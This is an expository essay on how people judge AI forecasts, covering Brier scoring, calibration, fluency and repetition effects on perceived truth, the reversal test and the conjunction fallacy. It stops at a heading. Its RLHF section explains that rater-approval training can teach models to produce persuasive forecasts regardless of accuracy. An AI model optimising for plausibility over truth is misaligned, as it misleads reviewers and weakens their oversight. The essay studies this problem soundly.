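# Plausibility and correctness in the human oversight of AI predictions

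## How people check an AI prediction

In human oversight of AI, people review what an AI system produces and decide whether to rely on it. Predictions are hard to review because the outcome has not happened yet. Reviewers therefore often read the prediction and any reasons given for it, and judge whether it seems right. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades. AI researchers became interested in it more recently, because developers now use people's ratings of AI outputs to train their models.

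*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecaster, made by the start-up FutureSearch, is a language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources and a written explanation, which forecasters call a *rationale*. The rationale listed several obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. The project's own roadmap puts products at least five to seven years away. People may not bother with a regular nasal spray for a mild illness, and the US does not track colds well enough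 to show a halving even if it happened.

It reads well. Suppose a reviewer at a foundation has to accept or reject the 7% this week because a grant depends on it. The reviewer would have to decide before the outcome is known, even if the event were two years away instead of fourteen.

### Waiting, testing and reading

Alexander asked, "But is it true?" and added that ideally one would wait until 2040 to find out. Waiting is the traditional way to judge forecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected checkable predictions from political and economic experts, waited, and reported in 2005 that the experts had barely done better than chance. A question's *resolution* is the point at which its answer is settled. Sometimes a question resolves soon enough for the answer to be useful. For example, FutureSearch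 lists a 93% forecast that Anthropic would trade publicly before OpenAI, which resolved yes on 19 November 2026. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a question about a US election can take years to resolve.

A reviewer who can't wait for the outcome can often check parts of the rationale against what is already known. The AI cited a 2025 trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light made no significant difference to infections, for example, and the reviewer can read the trial to check that claim. The reviewer can also test the forecaster on questions that have already resolved, which forecasters call backtesting. Language models suit backtesting because their training data stop at a known date, the knowledge cutoff, and a model should have no information about anything later.

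The answers can easily leak into a backtest, though. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with a search tool can find reports from after the event, and a newer model may have the event in its training data. Either way, the test measures recall. As a remedy, the paper replays resolved prediction markets and lets the model read only Reddit posts from before a chosen date. Even a backtest without leaks is evidence about the forecaster, and the reviewer still has to guess whether skill at predicting elections, for example, carries over to cold viruses in 2040.

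Or the reviewer can read what the AI wrote and rate how right it seems. This takes a few minutes and works for any question. AI researchers use the word *rater* for a person, or a model standing in for one, who scores outputs this way. One document a reviewer could read like this is Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents forecasts from three AI companies with the reasoning behind each, next to expert and community figures. The worry is that experts and language models share, in Harford's phrase, "a talent for plausible self-justification".

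### Plausibility, correctness and validation

*Plausibility* is how likely a prediction or analysis seems to a reader. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so two people can disagree about it without either being mistaken. *Correctness* means truth for a yes-or-no claim and accuracy over many resolved questions for probability forecasts. *Validation* is a check that would probably have come out differently if the prediction had been wrong.

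By that last definition, rereading the four reasons and finding them convincing again validates the forecast only if a wrong forecast would have read worse. Alexander used a slightly better check, which was to compare the forecast with two others. A second AI forecaster gave the cold question 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave it 5–10%. This comparison would probably have exposed an error that only one forecaster made, such as misreading the question. It would not expose an error that all three shared, and they could all have relied on the same fifty years of failed vaccines.

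Plausible predictions can turn out to be wrong. In October 2022, a Bloomberg Economics model using 13 economic and financial indicators estimated a 100% chance of a US recession within twelve months. BNN Bloomberg reported this alongside a survey of 42 economists that put the chance at 60%, and TIME's *Forecasts for U.S. Recession Within Year Rise in Blow to Biden* (2022) described a recession as "effectively certain" based on the model's projections. With inflation near a four-decade high, the prediction was easy to believe. No recession occurred in those twelve months, though in October 2023 Fortune (2023) was still publishing reasons to expect one.

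A correct prediction can also sound implausible, even to top forecasters. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize, and until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters that summer gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one within the year. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved one. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that they sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the proof had passed certification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the steps.

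How well a prediction scores can depend heavily on the exact wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. (Tetlock and his collaborators first used "superforecaster" for the most accurate 2% of entrants in a forecasting tournament.) His estimate was so low because the question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which the institute's rules don't allow until two years after publication. A proof already exists, but it dates from September 2026 and can't meet that condition before late 2028, so the 2% looks likely to score very well.

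The event happening doesn't prove the 5% forecast wrong, because things with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that longer record makes bad luck a weak excuse in this case. One outcome can refute a forecaster who said 0% or 100%, as it did the recession model. Judging whether probabilities in between are correct takes many questions and some arithmetic.

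### Calibration, base rates and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so nobody can assess it from the forecasts alone. In an early example from the US Weather Bureau, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the stated chance was 80% or higher, it rained about half the time.

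The *base rate* is how often events of a given kind happen. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The base rate is therefore a useful minimum to beat, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses it to test whether a model adds any predictive information. The AI's remark about fifty years of failed vaccine work was a rough appeal to a base rate.

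The *Brier score* measures a forecast's error as (p − o)², averaged over all the questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81. The economists gave the recession, which didn't happen, a probability of 0.6 and scored 0.36, while the model's 100% scored 1, the worst possible. Counting right and wrong answers would have given the two forecasts the same result. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25.

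Brier's original score added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. In a worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores are about 0.10 and 0.21.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting a probability they didn't believe. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, the table gives the score for several possible answers and each answer's average score over many such events.

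| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

For the honest answer the sum is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For 0.95 it is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. In general, if the true chance is t and the forecaster says p, the expected score is t(1 − t) + (p − t)². The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals t. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule with this feature *strictly proper*: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their actual belief, and any other answer does worse. (They treat scores as rewards, so in their paper higher is better.)

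Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, with lower scores being better. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 0.7 would average 0.42 and a forecast of 1.0 would average 0.30, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate. Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who bluffs with zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself", because exaggerating worsens his average score.

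But this holds only on average. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.95 will outscore one who says 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten, so a reviewer who sees only one outcome will usually see the exaggerated forecast score better. Scores are also hard to compare when the questions differ, since, as Alexander points out, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. The best specialised AI forecasters now score about the same as superforecasters, 68.8 against 68.9 on the index that Harford cites, though these cautions apply to that comparison too.

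### How ratings become a training target

None of this scoring can happen until a prediction resolves, but people can rate a prediction immediately. This is one reason ratings are also used to build the models, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early version, in which contractors compared pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a program playing Atari games. They usually picked the better clip within three to five seconds.

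The researchers then fitted a *reward model*, a model that predicts human ratings, to those choices. It gives each clip a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If r is 1 higher for A than for B, that chance is 73%, and if it is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. The program being trained then practised to increase the reward this model predicted. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

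With language models, the raters compare written answers. Lambert (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct. Developers now also train on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, but they still collect preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. No program can yet check a forecast about 2040, and a rater who scores one now has little to judge it by except how it reads. A model trained on such scores learns to produce the answers raters prefer, whether or not they are accurate.

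### Predictions that resolve too late or never

Long-range forecasts are hard to check against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chance of various catastrophes. It also cites human experts, who thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. People setting policy now can't wait until 2050 for the outcome, and the outcome could be the catastrophe itself. If no catastrophe happened, that would be only weak evidence for the 2% estimate, because it would also be the most likely result if the true chance were 10%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models on the dashboard submit their probabilities with a short rationale and key sources, so its readers are in much the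 same position as the reviewer with the 7%.

Conditional forecasts have a different defect, which is that half of the comparison never takes place. Alexander gives the example of forecasting how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so no one can observe the market under both outcomes. Prediction markets have to refund conditional bets when the condition isn't met.

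Causal forecasts are even harder to check. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer might be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 makes voters turn to the Democrats and then lasts into 2027. The forecast could be accurate without showing whether voting for Democrats harms the economy, which is what the person wanted to know. Markets can't pay out on that question because nobody observes the answer. Alexander describes a workaround in which an AI forecasts every combination of many background conditions (ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 branches) and compares branches that differ only in who wins. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. To make causal forecasts possible to study, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use Freeciv, a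 strategy game in which they can load an old save, change only one thing and see what happens.

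## What the feeling that a prediction is obvious can and cannot show

A reviewer may read that the number of colds in the US probably won't halve by 2040, because so many viruses cause them, and feel that this is obviously right. *Felt obviousness* is that feeling, whatever its cause. It could come from knowing virology, from the clarity of the prose, or from having read an article on the same theme last month.

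The feeling that a prediction is obvious is different from familiarity, the sense of having met a claim before. Most people have heard that NASA faked the moon landings, but few find it obvious. The feeling is also different from understanding, since a reader can follow every step of a rationale and still think the conclusion is wrong. It is different from confidence, which is the probability the reader would put on the claim. A reviewer who has often been wrong about forecasts that seemed obvious might find a new one obvious and give it only 60%. Finding a claim obvious is also not enough to know it, because the claim has to be true and the reader needs good grounds for believing it.

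Psychologists who study reasoning make a similar distinction. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) use *feeling of rightness* for how right a person's first answer seems to them, and *final confidence* for the probability they give that their final answer is correct. After thinking for ten minutes, a person can still have a strong feeling of rightness about their first answer but low confidence in it.

### How ease of reading passes for truth

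*Processing fluency* is the ease with which someone reads, understands or recalls a statement. According to Schwarz (2023), people are more likely to accept a statement as true when they can process it easily, even if the ease has an incidental cause. Readers notice the ease but not its cause, so if they are wondering whether the statement is true, they take the ease as a sign that it is.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review several ways to produce this ease. People read a statement more easily if they have seen it or something similar before, or if the print stands out from the background. Rhyme also helps. People were more likely to think "Birds of a feather flock together" was true than a version ending in "conjointly", which makes the same claim. Readers seem unable to tell these causes apart.

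Repetition is the best-studied cause. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate 60 statements for truth on three occasions, two weeks apart. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and were plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. Twenty appeared each time, and the rest were new. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the others didn't change. The rise occurred for both true and false statements, but it was modest and left the repeated statements only a little above the middle of the scale.

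Some of this could be sensible reasoning, since a person who remembers hearing a claim twice may conclude that two sources agree on it. But Reber and Unkelbach point out that repetition also makes a statement more believable to people who don't recognise it. Begg and colleagues told participants that every statement from a male source was false and every statement from a female source true, or the reverse. Participants later judged the statements labelled false to be true more often than new statements. Repetition can also mislead people who know the right answer. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that it led some people to believe that a sari is a short skirt worn by Scots, although the same people could name the kilt in a quiz.

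In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read, even without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, changing only the colour of the text. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that.

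This result is less certain than the one on repetition. The effect was small, at d = 0.13 (d is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation), whereas a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues put the effect of repetition at 0.49. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them truer. Legibility probably matters little to someone reviewing AI forecasts, because they all appear in much the same type, but repetition could matter a good deal, because a language model learns from text that its readers have also read.

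People seem to learn the link between ease and truth from experience, and they can unlearn it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained participants on statements whose colour made them easy or hard to read. The easy ones were all false and the hard ones all true. Afterwards, participants judged hard-to-read statements to be true more often. The training also carried over to repetition, making them suspicious of statements they had seen before. Reber and Unkelbach compare this to reading murder mysteries, where experienced readers know that the easy solution is never the right one. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make information seem more fake, which is another sign that the link is flexible.

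In principle, raters could learn to distrust polished forecasts if those forecasts were wrong more often than others. Unkelbach's participants could learn because they knew which training statements were true, but a rater who scores forecasts about 2040 doesn't get that feedback.

### Moments of insight and the feeling of rightness

A claim can also suddenly come to feel true in the "aha" moment of solving a puzzle. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) induced such moments in an experiment with 300 participants. Participants unscrambled an anagram in each statement and then rated how true the statement was. Indiana Public Media (2023) gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals".

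Participants rated statements as more true, including false ones, when they had solved an anagram in them. The effect was especially strong when they reported an aha moment (d = 0.63), even though solving the anagram is no evidence for the statement. Working out that "ithlium" is "lithium", for example, is no evidence about the weight of metals. The follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, included a direct replication with 3,000 participants and found the same effect for beliefs that are hard to prove, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". A second experiment, with 1,564 people, found that the effect occurred only when the aha moment and the statement came at the same time.

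People have a reason to trust the feeling in ordinary life. Warren (2022) explains in *Aha! moments give a "ring of truth" to completely unrelated statements* that people have aha moments more often when they reach a correct solution than when they reach an incorrect one. The anagrams exploit the habit of trusting that feeling, which usually works. Warren also quotes the researchers' warning that advertisers and the media may use induced insight to persuade.

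A rationale could have this effect without anyone intending it. The reader of the cold forecast might suddenly realize that the US could halve its colds and have no way of showing it. That insight about measurement is real, but the satisfaction of having it might make the whole 7% forecast feel right, even though the forecast also depends on the other obstacles. This is a guess, since the participants in these experiments read single sentences, not forecasts.

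The feeling also affects how hard people look for mistakes. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), Thompson and colleagues gave participants logic problems and problems about base rates, and measured how quickly a first answer came to mind. Answers that came faster felt more right, and people spent less time reconsidering the answers that felt more right and changed them less often.

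A fast answer can be wrong. In Wason's selection task, people see four cards, showing A, D, 3 and 7, and a rule: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They have to pick the cards that would test the rule. Many pick the A and the 3 because the rule mentions them, but nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule, while an A on the back of the 7 would. In an experiment, 104 people decided about one card at a time. They made choices that matched the wording of the rule faster than other choices. These choices also felt more right to them, and they rethought them less.

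These participants were judging their own answers, not an AI's. But if the same thing happens when people review an AI's forecasts, they will do the least checking on the forecasts that feel most obvious, and will have few chances to discover that the feeling was wrong.

### The reversal test

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a study of more than 600,000 American soldiers of the Second World War, and began with a list of its findings. Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* reproduces part of the list: better-educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than less-educated men, men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

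It is easy to explain why better-educated soldiers would be more neurotic than less-educated ones, or why Southerners would adjust to a hot climate better than Northerners. *Hindsight Devalues Science*, on Read the Sequences, gives as reasons that intellectuals are less prepared for the stress of battle than street-smart people and that Southerners are used to hot weather. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone would spend money to establish such obvious things, then revealed that every statement on the list was the opposite of what the researchers had found. Less-educated soldiers had been more neurotic, and Southerners had adjusted to the climate no better than Northerners.

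Lazarsfeld didn't measure anyone's reaction, so the demonstration works only on readers who notice themselves agreeing. Later researchers did measure it. Baratz showed college students pairs of opposite findings. One pair said that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession (true) or a smaller share (false). As Read the Sequences recounts, students rated either version as what they would have predicted. Knowing a supposed result changes what people think they expected. By 1991 the education researcher N. L. Gage could cite two studies in which people called contradictory findings obvious. Education Week's *Column One* (1991) quotes Gage's conclusion that people find "almost any reasonable statement" about human behaviour obvious.

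Wong (1995) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Research on Teaching*, with 12 findings about teaching and 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some volunteers saw both a finding and its opposite and tried to pick the real one. Others saw only one version, real or reversed, and rated how obvious it was. A third group saw one version with an explanation. People could not always tell the real findings from the reversed ones, and explanations tended to raise the ratings of obviousness. Knowing more about teaching had no consistent effect.

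"Not always" is a weaker result than Lazarsfeld's trick might suggest, since people may have recognised some of the findings. The result on explanations matters more for AI forecasts, because these usually come with a rationale, and a writer can supply one for either side. The Society for the Teaching of Psychology's *Is Psychology the Science of the Obvious?*, a set of notes on a classroom version of the demonstration, observes that a plausible story is easy to construct whichever way a result comes out. Psychologists with doctorates guessed the results no better than students did.

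These experiments suggest that any reviewer can test the feeling that a prediction is obvious by checking whether the opposite prediction would have felt as obvious. For the cold forecast, the reviewer could ask the same AI to write the best case for 50%, with as many sources and equally good prose, and give each version to a different colleague. Each colleague would see only one version, because someone who has just accepted one will read the other as an objection to it. If both colleagues find their version plainly right, the feeling of obviousness is no reason to prefer 7% over 50%.

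If only the 7% version seems right, the feeling has passed the test, but the forecast could still be wrong. The colleagues may share a mistaken assumption, or the AI may have written the second version less well. A feeling based on solid knowledge will usually pass; for example, few people would find it obvious that aluminium is heavier than gold, however good the explanation.

### When the feeling is a good guide

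Reber and Unkelbach accept the experiments on fluency but still defend trusting it. They argue that false statements are less common in everyday life than in experiments, where typically half the statements are false. Speakers mostly say what they believe, and a study of cancer information on Wikipedia found an inaccuracy rate of under 2%. A true statement should also come up more often than any particular false one. Only one figure for the height of the Great Pyramid is right and countless others are wrong, so the right figure is the one people are likely to meet repeatedly. True statements are also consistent with one another, and people process consistent material more easily, even when they haven't noticed the consistency.

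Familiarity is not always a reliable sign that a claim is true. Advertisers and political campaigners repeat false claims because repetition makes them more believable, and authoritarian governments suppress true claims to keep people from becoming familiar with them. Remembering that a source is untrustworthy helps only for a time, because people can forget where a claim came from and still find it familiar.

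The argument from repetition applies poorly to forecasts. The correct height of a pyramid gets repeated because people can measure the pyramid. Nobody can yet count how many colds people will catch in 2040, so a wrong forecast of that number can circulate as widely as a right one. In 2022, for example, wrong forecasts of a US recession circulated widely. The argument from consistency applies better. If a rationale contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, and a reader may sense the contradiction before being able to identify it. But many consistent rationales still lead to wrong forecasts.

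### What the feeling is worth

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. To apply it to the feeling that a forecast is obvious, we need to know what share of forecasts are right, how often right forecasts feel obvious, and how often wrong ones do.

P(right | obvious) = P(obvious | right) × P(right) / [P(obvious | right) × P(right) + P(obvious | wrong) × P(wrong)]

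Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and 60% are right. Suppose also that 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones feel obvious to a certain reviewer. (These figures are invented.)

| | Feels obvious | Does not feel obvious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Share that are right | 66% | 33% | 60% |

The feeling that a prediction is obvious raises the chance that it is right from 60% to about 66%. This increase is useful, but much smaller than the reviewer might expect after noticing that nine out of ten correct predictions had felt obvious, because 70% of incorrect predictions had felt obvious too. Multiplying the odds before the feeling by the ratio of these two rates gives the odds after it: 1.5 × 9/7 is about 1.93, which is a probability of about 66%.

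If the AI's writing improved until 95% of its right predictions and 93% of its wrong ones felt obvious, 570 of the 942 obvious-seeming predictions would be right. The feeling would then raise the chance that a prediction is right only from 60% to 60.5%. The reviewer would find more of the AI's work convincing than before, but would learn almost nothing from being convinced. Training a model on raters' approval can bring these two rates closer together.

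If true and false predictions feel obvious equally often, the feeling is no evidence that a prediction is true. Reber and Unkelbach build their model on this case. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, or easy to process, so the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among those a person has met. In an experiment they cite, students judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of such statements are true, these judgements will be correct 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. That meets Reber and Unkelbach's standard of doing better than chance, but a person who believed every repeated statement would be correct 90% of the time. On these assumptions, the good results come from the honesty of the sources, and the feeling doesn't help anyone identify the false statements. Reber and Unkelbach consider their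 assumption of equal fluency cautious, since fluency would be a better cue if false statements were less fluent.

A footnote in their paper describes the opposite case. One of the paper's reviewers supposed that only one in a thousand possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements but only one in a thousand false ones are fluent. True statements would then be about 333 times as likely to be fluent as false ones, yet a fluent statement would still have only a one in four chance of being true, because so few statements are true to begin with.

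How often right and wrong predictions seem obvious depends on the reader as well as the AI. If 60% of an AI's predictions are right, an expert who found 90% of the right ones obvious but only 30% of the wrong ones could use that feeling to select a group of predictions of which 82% are right. Given Wong's result on knowledge of teaching, it would be unwise to assume that an expert has this ability without testing it. One possible test is a backtest in which the expert, without knowing the answers, rates how obvious each prediction seems in both its original and its reversed form. One of the two forms must be right, so the ratings give an estimate of both rates. This may overestimate the expert's ability, because an AI's real mistakes are ones that its evidence seemed to support, and they probably sound more plausible than reversed predictions.

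When two colleagues both find a prediction obvious, the second feeling adds little to the first if both are responding to the same well-written rationale. If their feelings were independent, each with rates of 90% and 70%, together they would raise the chance that the prediction is correct to about 71%.

### Correct predictions that feel wrong

The same rule applies when a prediction seems implausible. In the table, 180 predictions don't feel obvious and only 60 of them are right, so the absence of the feeling lowers the chance that a prediction is right from 60% to 33%. For this reviewer, the absence of the feeling is stronger evidence than its presence, but rejecting all 180 predictions would still discard 60 correct ones. In the case with rates of 95% and 93%, only 58 predictions don't feel obvious and 30 of them are right, so rejecting them would discard more correct predictions than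 incorrect ones.

The loss may be larger in a field that is changing quickly, where much of what happens would have sounded strange a year earlier. Suppose that 40% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones seem implausible. A prediction that seems implausible then has a 55% chance of being right, only slightly below the original 60%, and a reviewer who rejects all of them discards 240 of the 600 correct predictions. These correct predictions are also likely to be the most useful, since a prediction the reviewer already believed wouldn't have changed any decision.

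Reber and Unkelbach's defence covers belief in statements that people have met before, and they say that it doesn't justify disbelief in new ones. A new claim can be hard to process only because it is new. A reviewer has better grounds for disbelief after finding a specific mistake, such as a trial that the rationale misreports, because other people can check the mistake and it would count against the forecast however easy or hard the text was to read.

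Even with the reversal test, people can dismiss a surprising prediction that is correct. With the Millennium Prize forecast, most people would have found "AI won't solve one this year" clearly more plausible than the opposite, but it was wrong.

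## Why detailed stories seem more probable

Early in 2026, someone trying to persuade a sceptic that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year could have said that a company's unreleased model would prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and that a computer would certify the proof. This detailed prediction is easier to believe than the bare one because a reader can picture it. Both came true, but the detailed one was less likely to, because it would have failed if the AI had solved a different problem or if no computer had certified the proof.

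*Narrative bias* is the tendency to find a claim more likely because it is part of a good story. A detail such as a cause or a motive can make a story more coherent, but it is also one more thing that has to be true.

### The conjunction rule

Under the *conjunction rule*, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds because P(B given A) is never more than 1.

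Suppose an AI predicts that US colds will halve by 2040 and tells a story in seven steps. Researchers find a nasal spray that blocks most cold viruses, it works in a large trial, regulators approve it, a company makes it cheaply, most Americans try it, they keep using it every winter, and the viruses don't become resistant. Let's generously assume that each step is 85% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two steps both happen is then 72%, the chance of the first four is 52%, and the chance of all seven is 0.85⁷, or about 32%. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each one likely, and may conclude that the whole story is likely too.

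A plan can have a 68% chance of failing even though no single step has more than a 15% chance of failing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warn that judging probabilities by imagining scenarios biases people towards expecting a plan to succeed, because success happens through a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that are each unlikely.

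The 32% is the chance that this whole story comes true. Colds could also halve for another reason, such as a vaccine, so the chance that they halve is at least 32%. The conjunction rule also applies only to details that are part of the prediction. If the spray had already worked in a large trial, learning that should make the reader more confident, because it would be evidence. The 200 viruses and the failed vaccines in the original rationale are also evidence. Predicted steps and evidence can look similar, so a reader has to tell them apart.

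### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland both happening. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the forecasters who judged it gave a probability more than three times as high on average.

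The same thing happened with other predictions. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in US oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In a similar study, 245 students gave an average estimate of 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood after an earthquake in California.

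No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Perhaps the people who read the short version didn't think of Poland and would have given a higher estimate if reminded. In that case, the short version misled its readers and the detail helped. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is weak evidence when the estimates were so low. Still, the two averages can't both be right, and someone who reads only one version can't notice the conflict.

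Causes and motives seem to be especially convincing details. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the longer statement. When the longer statement instead said that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, only 29% of another group chose it. Students also ranked possible findings of a police investigation, and rated "killed one of his employees" as more probable when it continued "to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more probable if the motive explains the act, seems likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. An AI forecaster with 212 sources looks for such details, as a good researcher would.

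Experts in the subject made this error too. In a study of 103 physicians, an average of 91% ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

### Is it only the wording?

The best-known version of the problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy and was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, a mistake called the *conjunction fallacy*.

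Gigerenzer (1991) objects that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory. If probability means how often something happens in the long run, it doesn't apply to one woman's job. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) add that "probable" can also mean plausible or believable in ordinary English, so people who choose the longer statement may be sensibly answering a different question. They might also read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", since the other option mentions feminism.

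Tversky and Kahneman had already tested some of these possibilities. When students rated each statement separately from 1 to 9, they had no reason to read the short one as excluding feminism, yet 82% still rated the longer one higher. When the short statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% still judged the longer one more probable. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a game with a coloured die. Its instructions didn't use the word "probability", so the word can't explain the results. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose a sequence of six rolls over a sequence of five that it contained, even though the longer sequence could never come up without the shorter one.

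Gigerenzer's case is stronger on frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes his argument that many such biases disappear when questions ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. The 1983 experiments partly support this. Students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% mistakenly gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake, and when students also estimated how many were over 55, only 11% did. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to produce the error, so these percentages don't show how common it is in everyday judgement.

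Wording therefore accounts for much of the error in some problems, but this gives someone overseeing an AI little reason to worry less. Asking about frequencies reduces the error by helping people see that one group contains the other, and a rater usually sees only the detailed version. If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right that people hear "probable" as "plausible", a rater asked how likely a forecast is may instead report how good the story is, without making any error in reasoning.

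### Support theory

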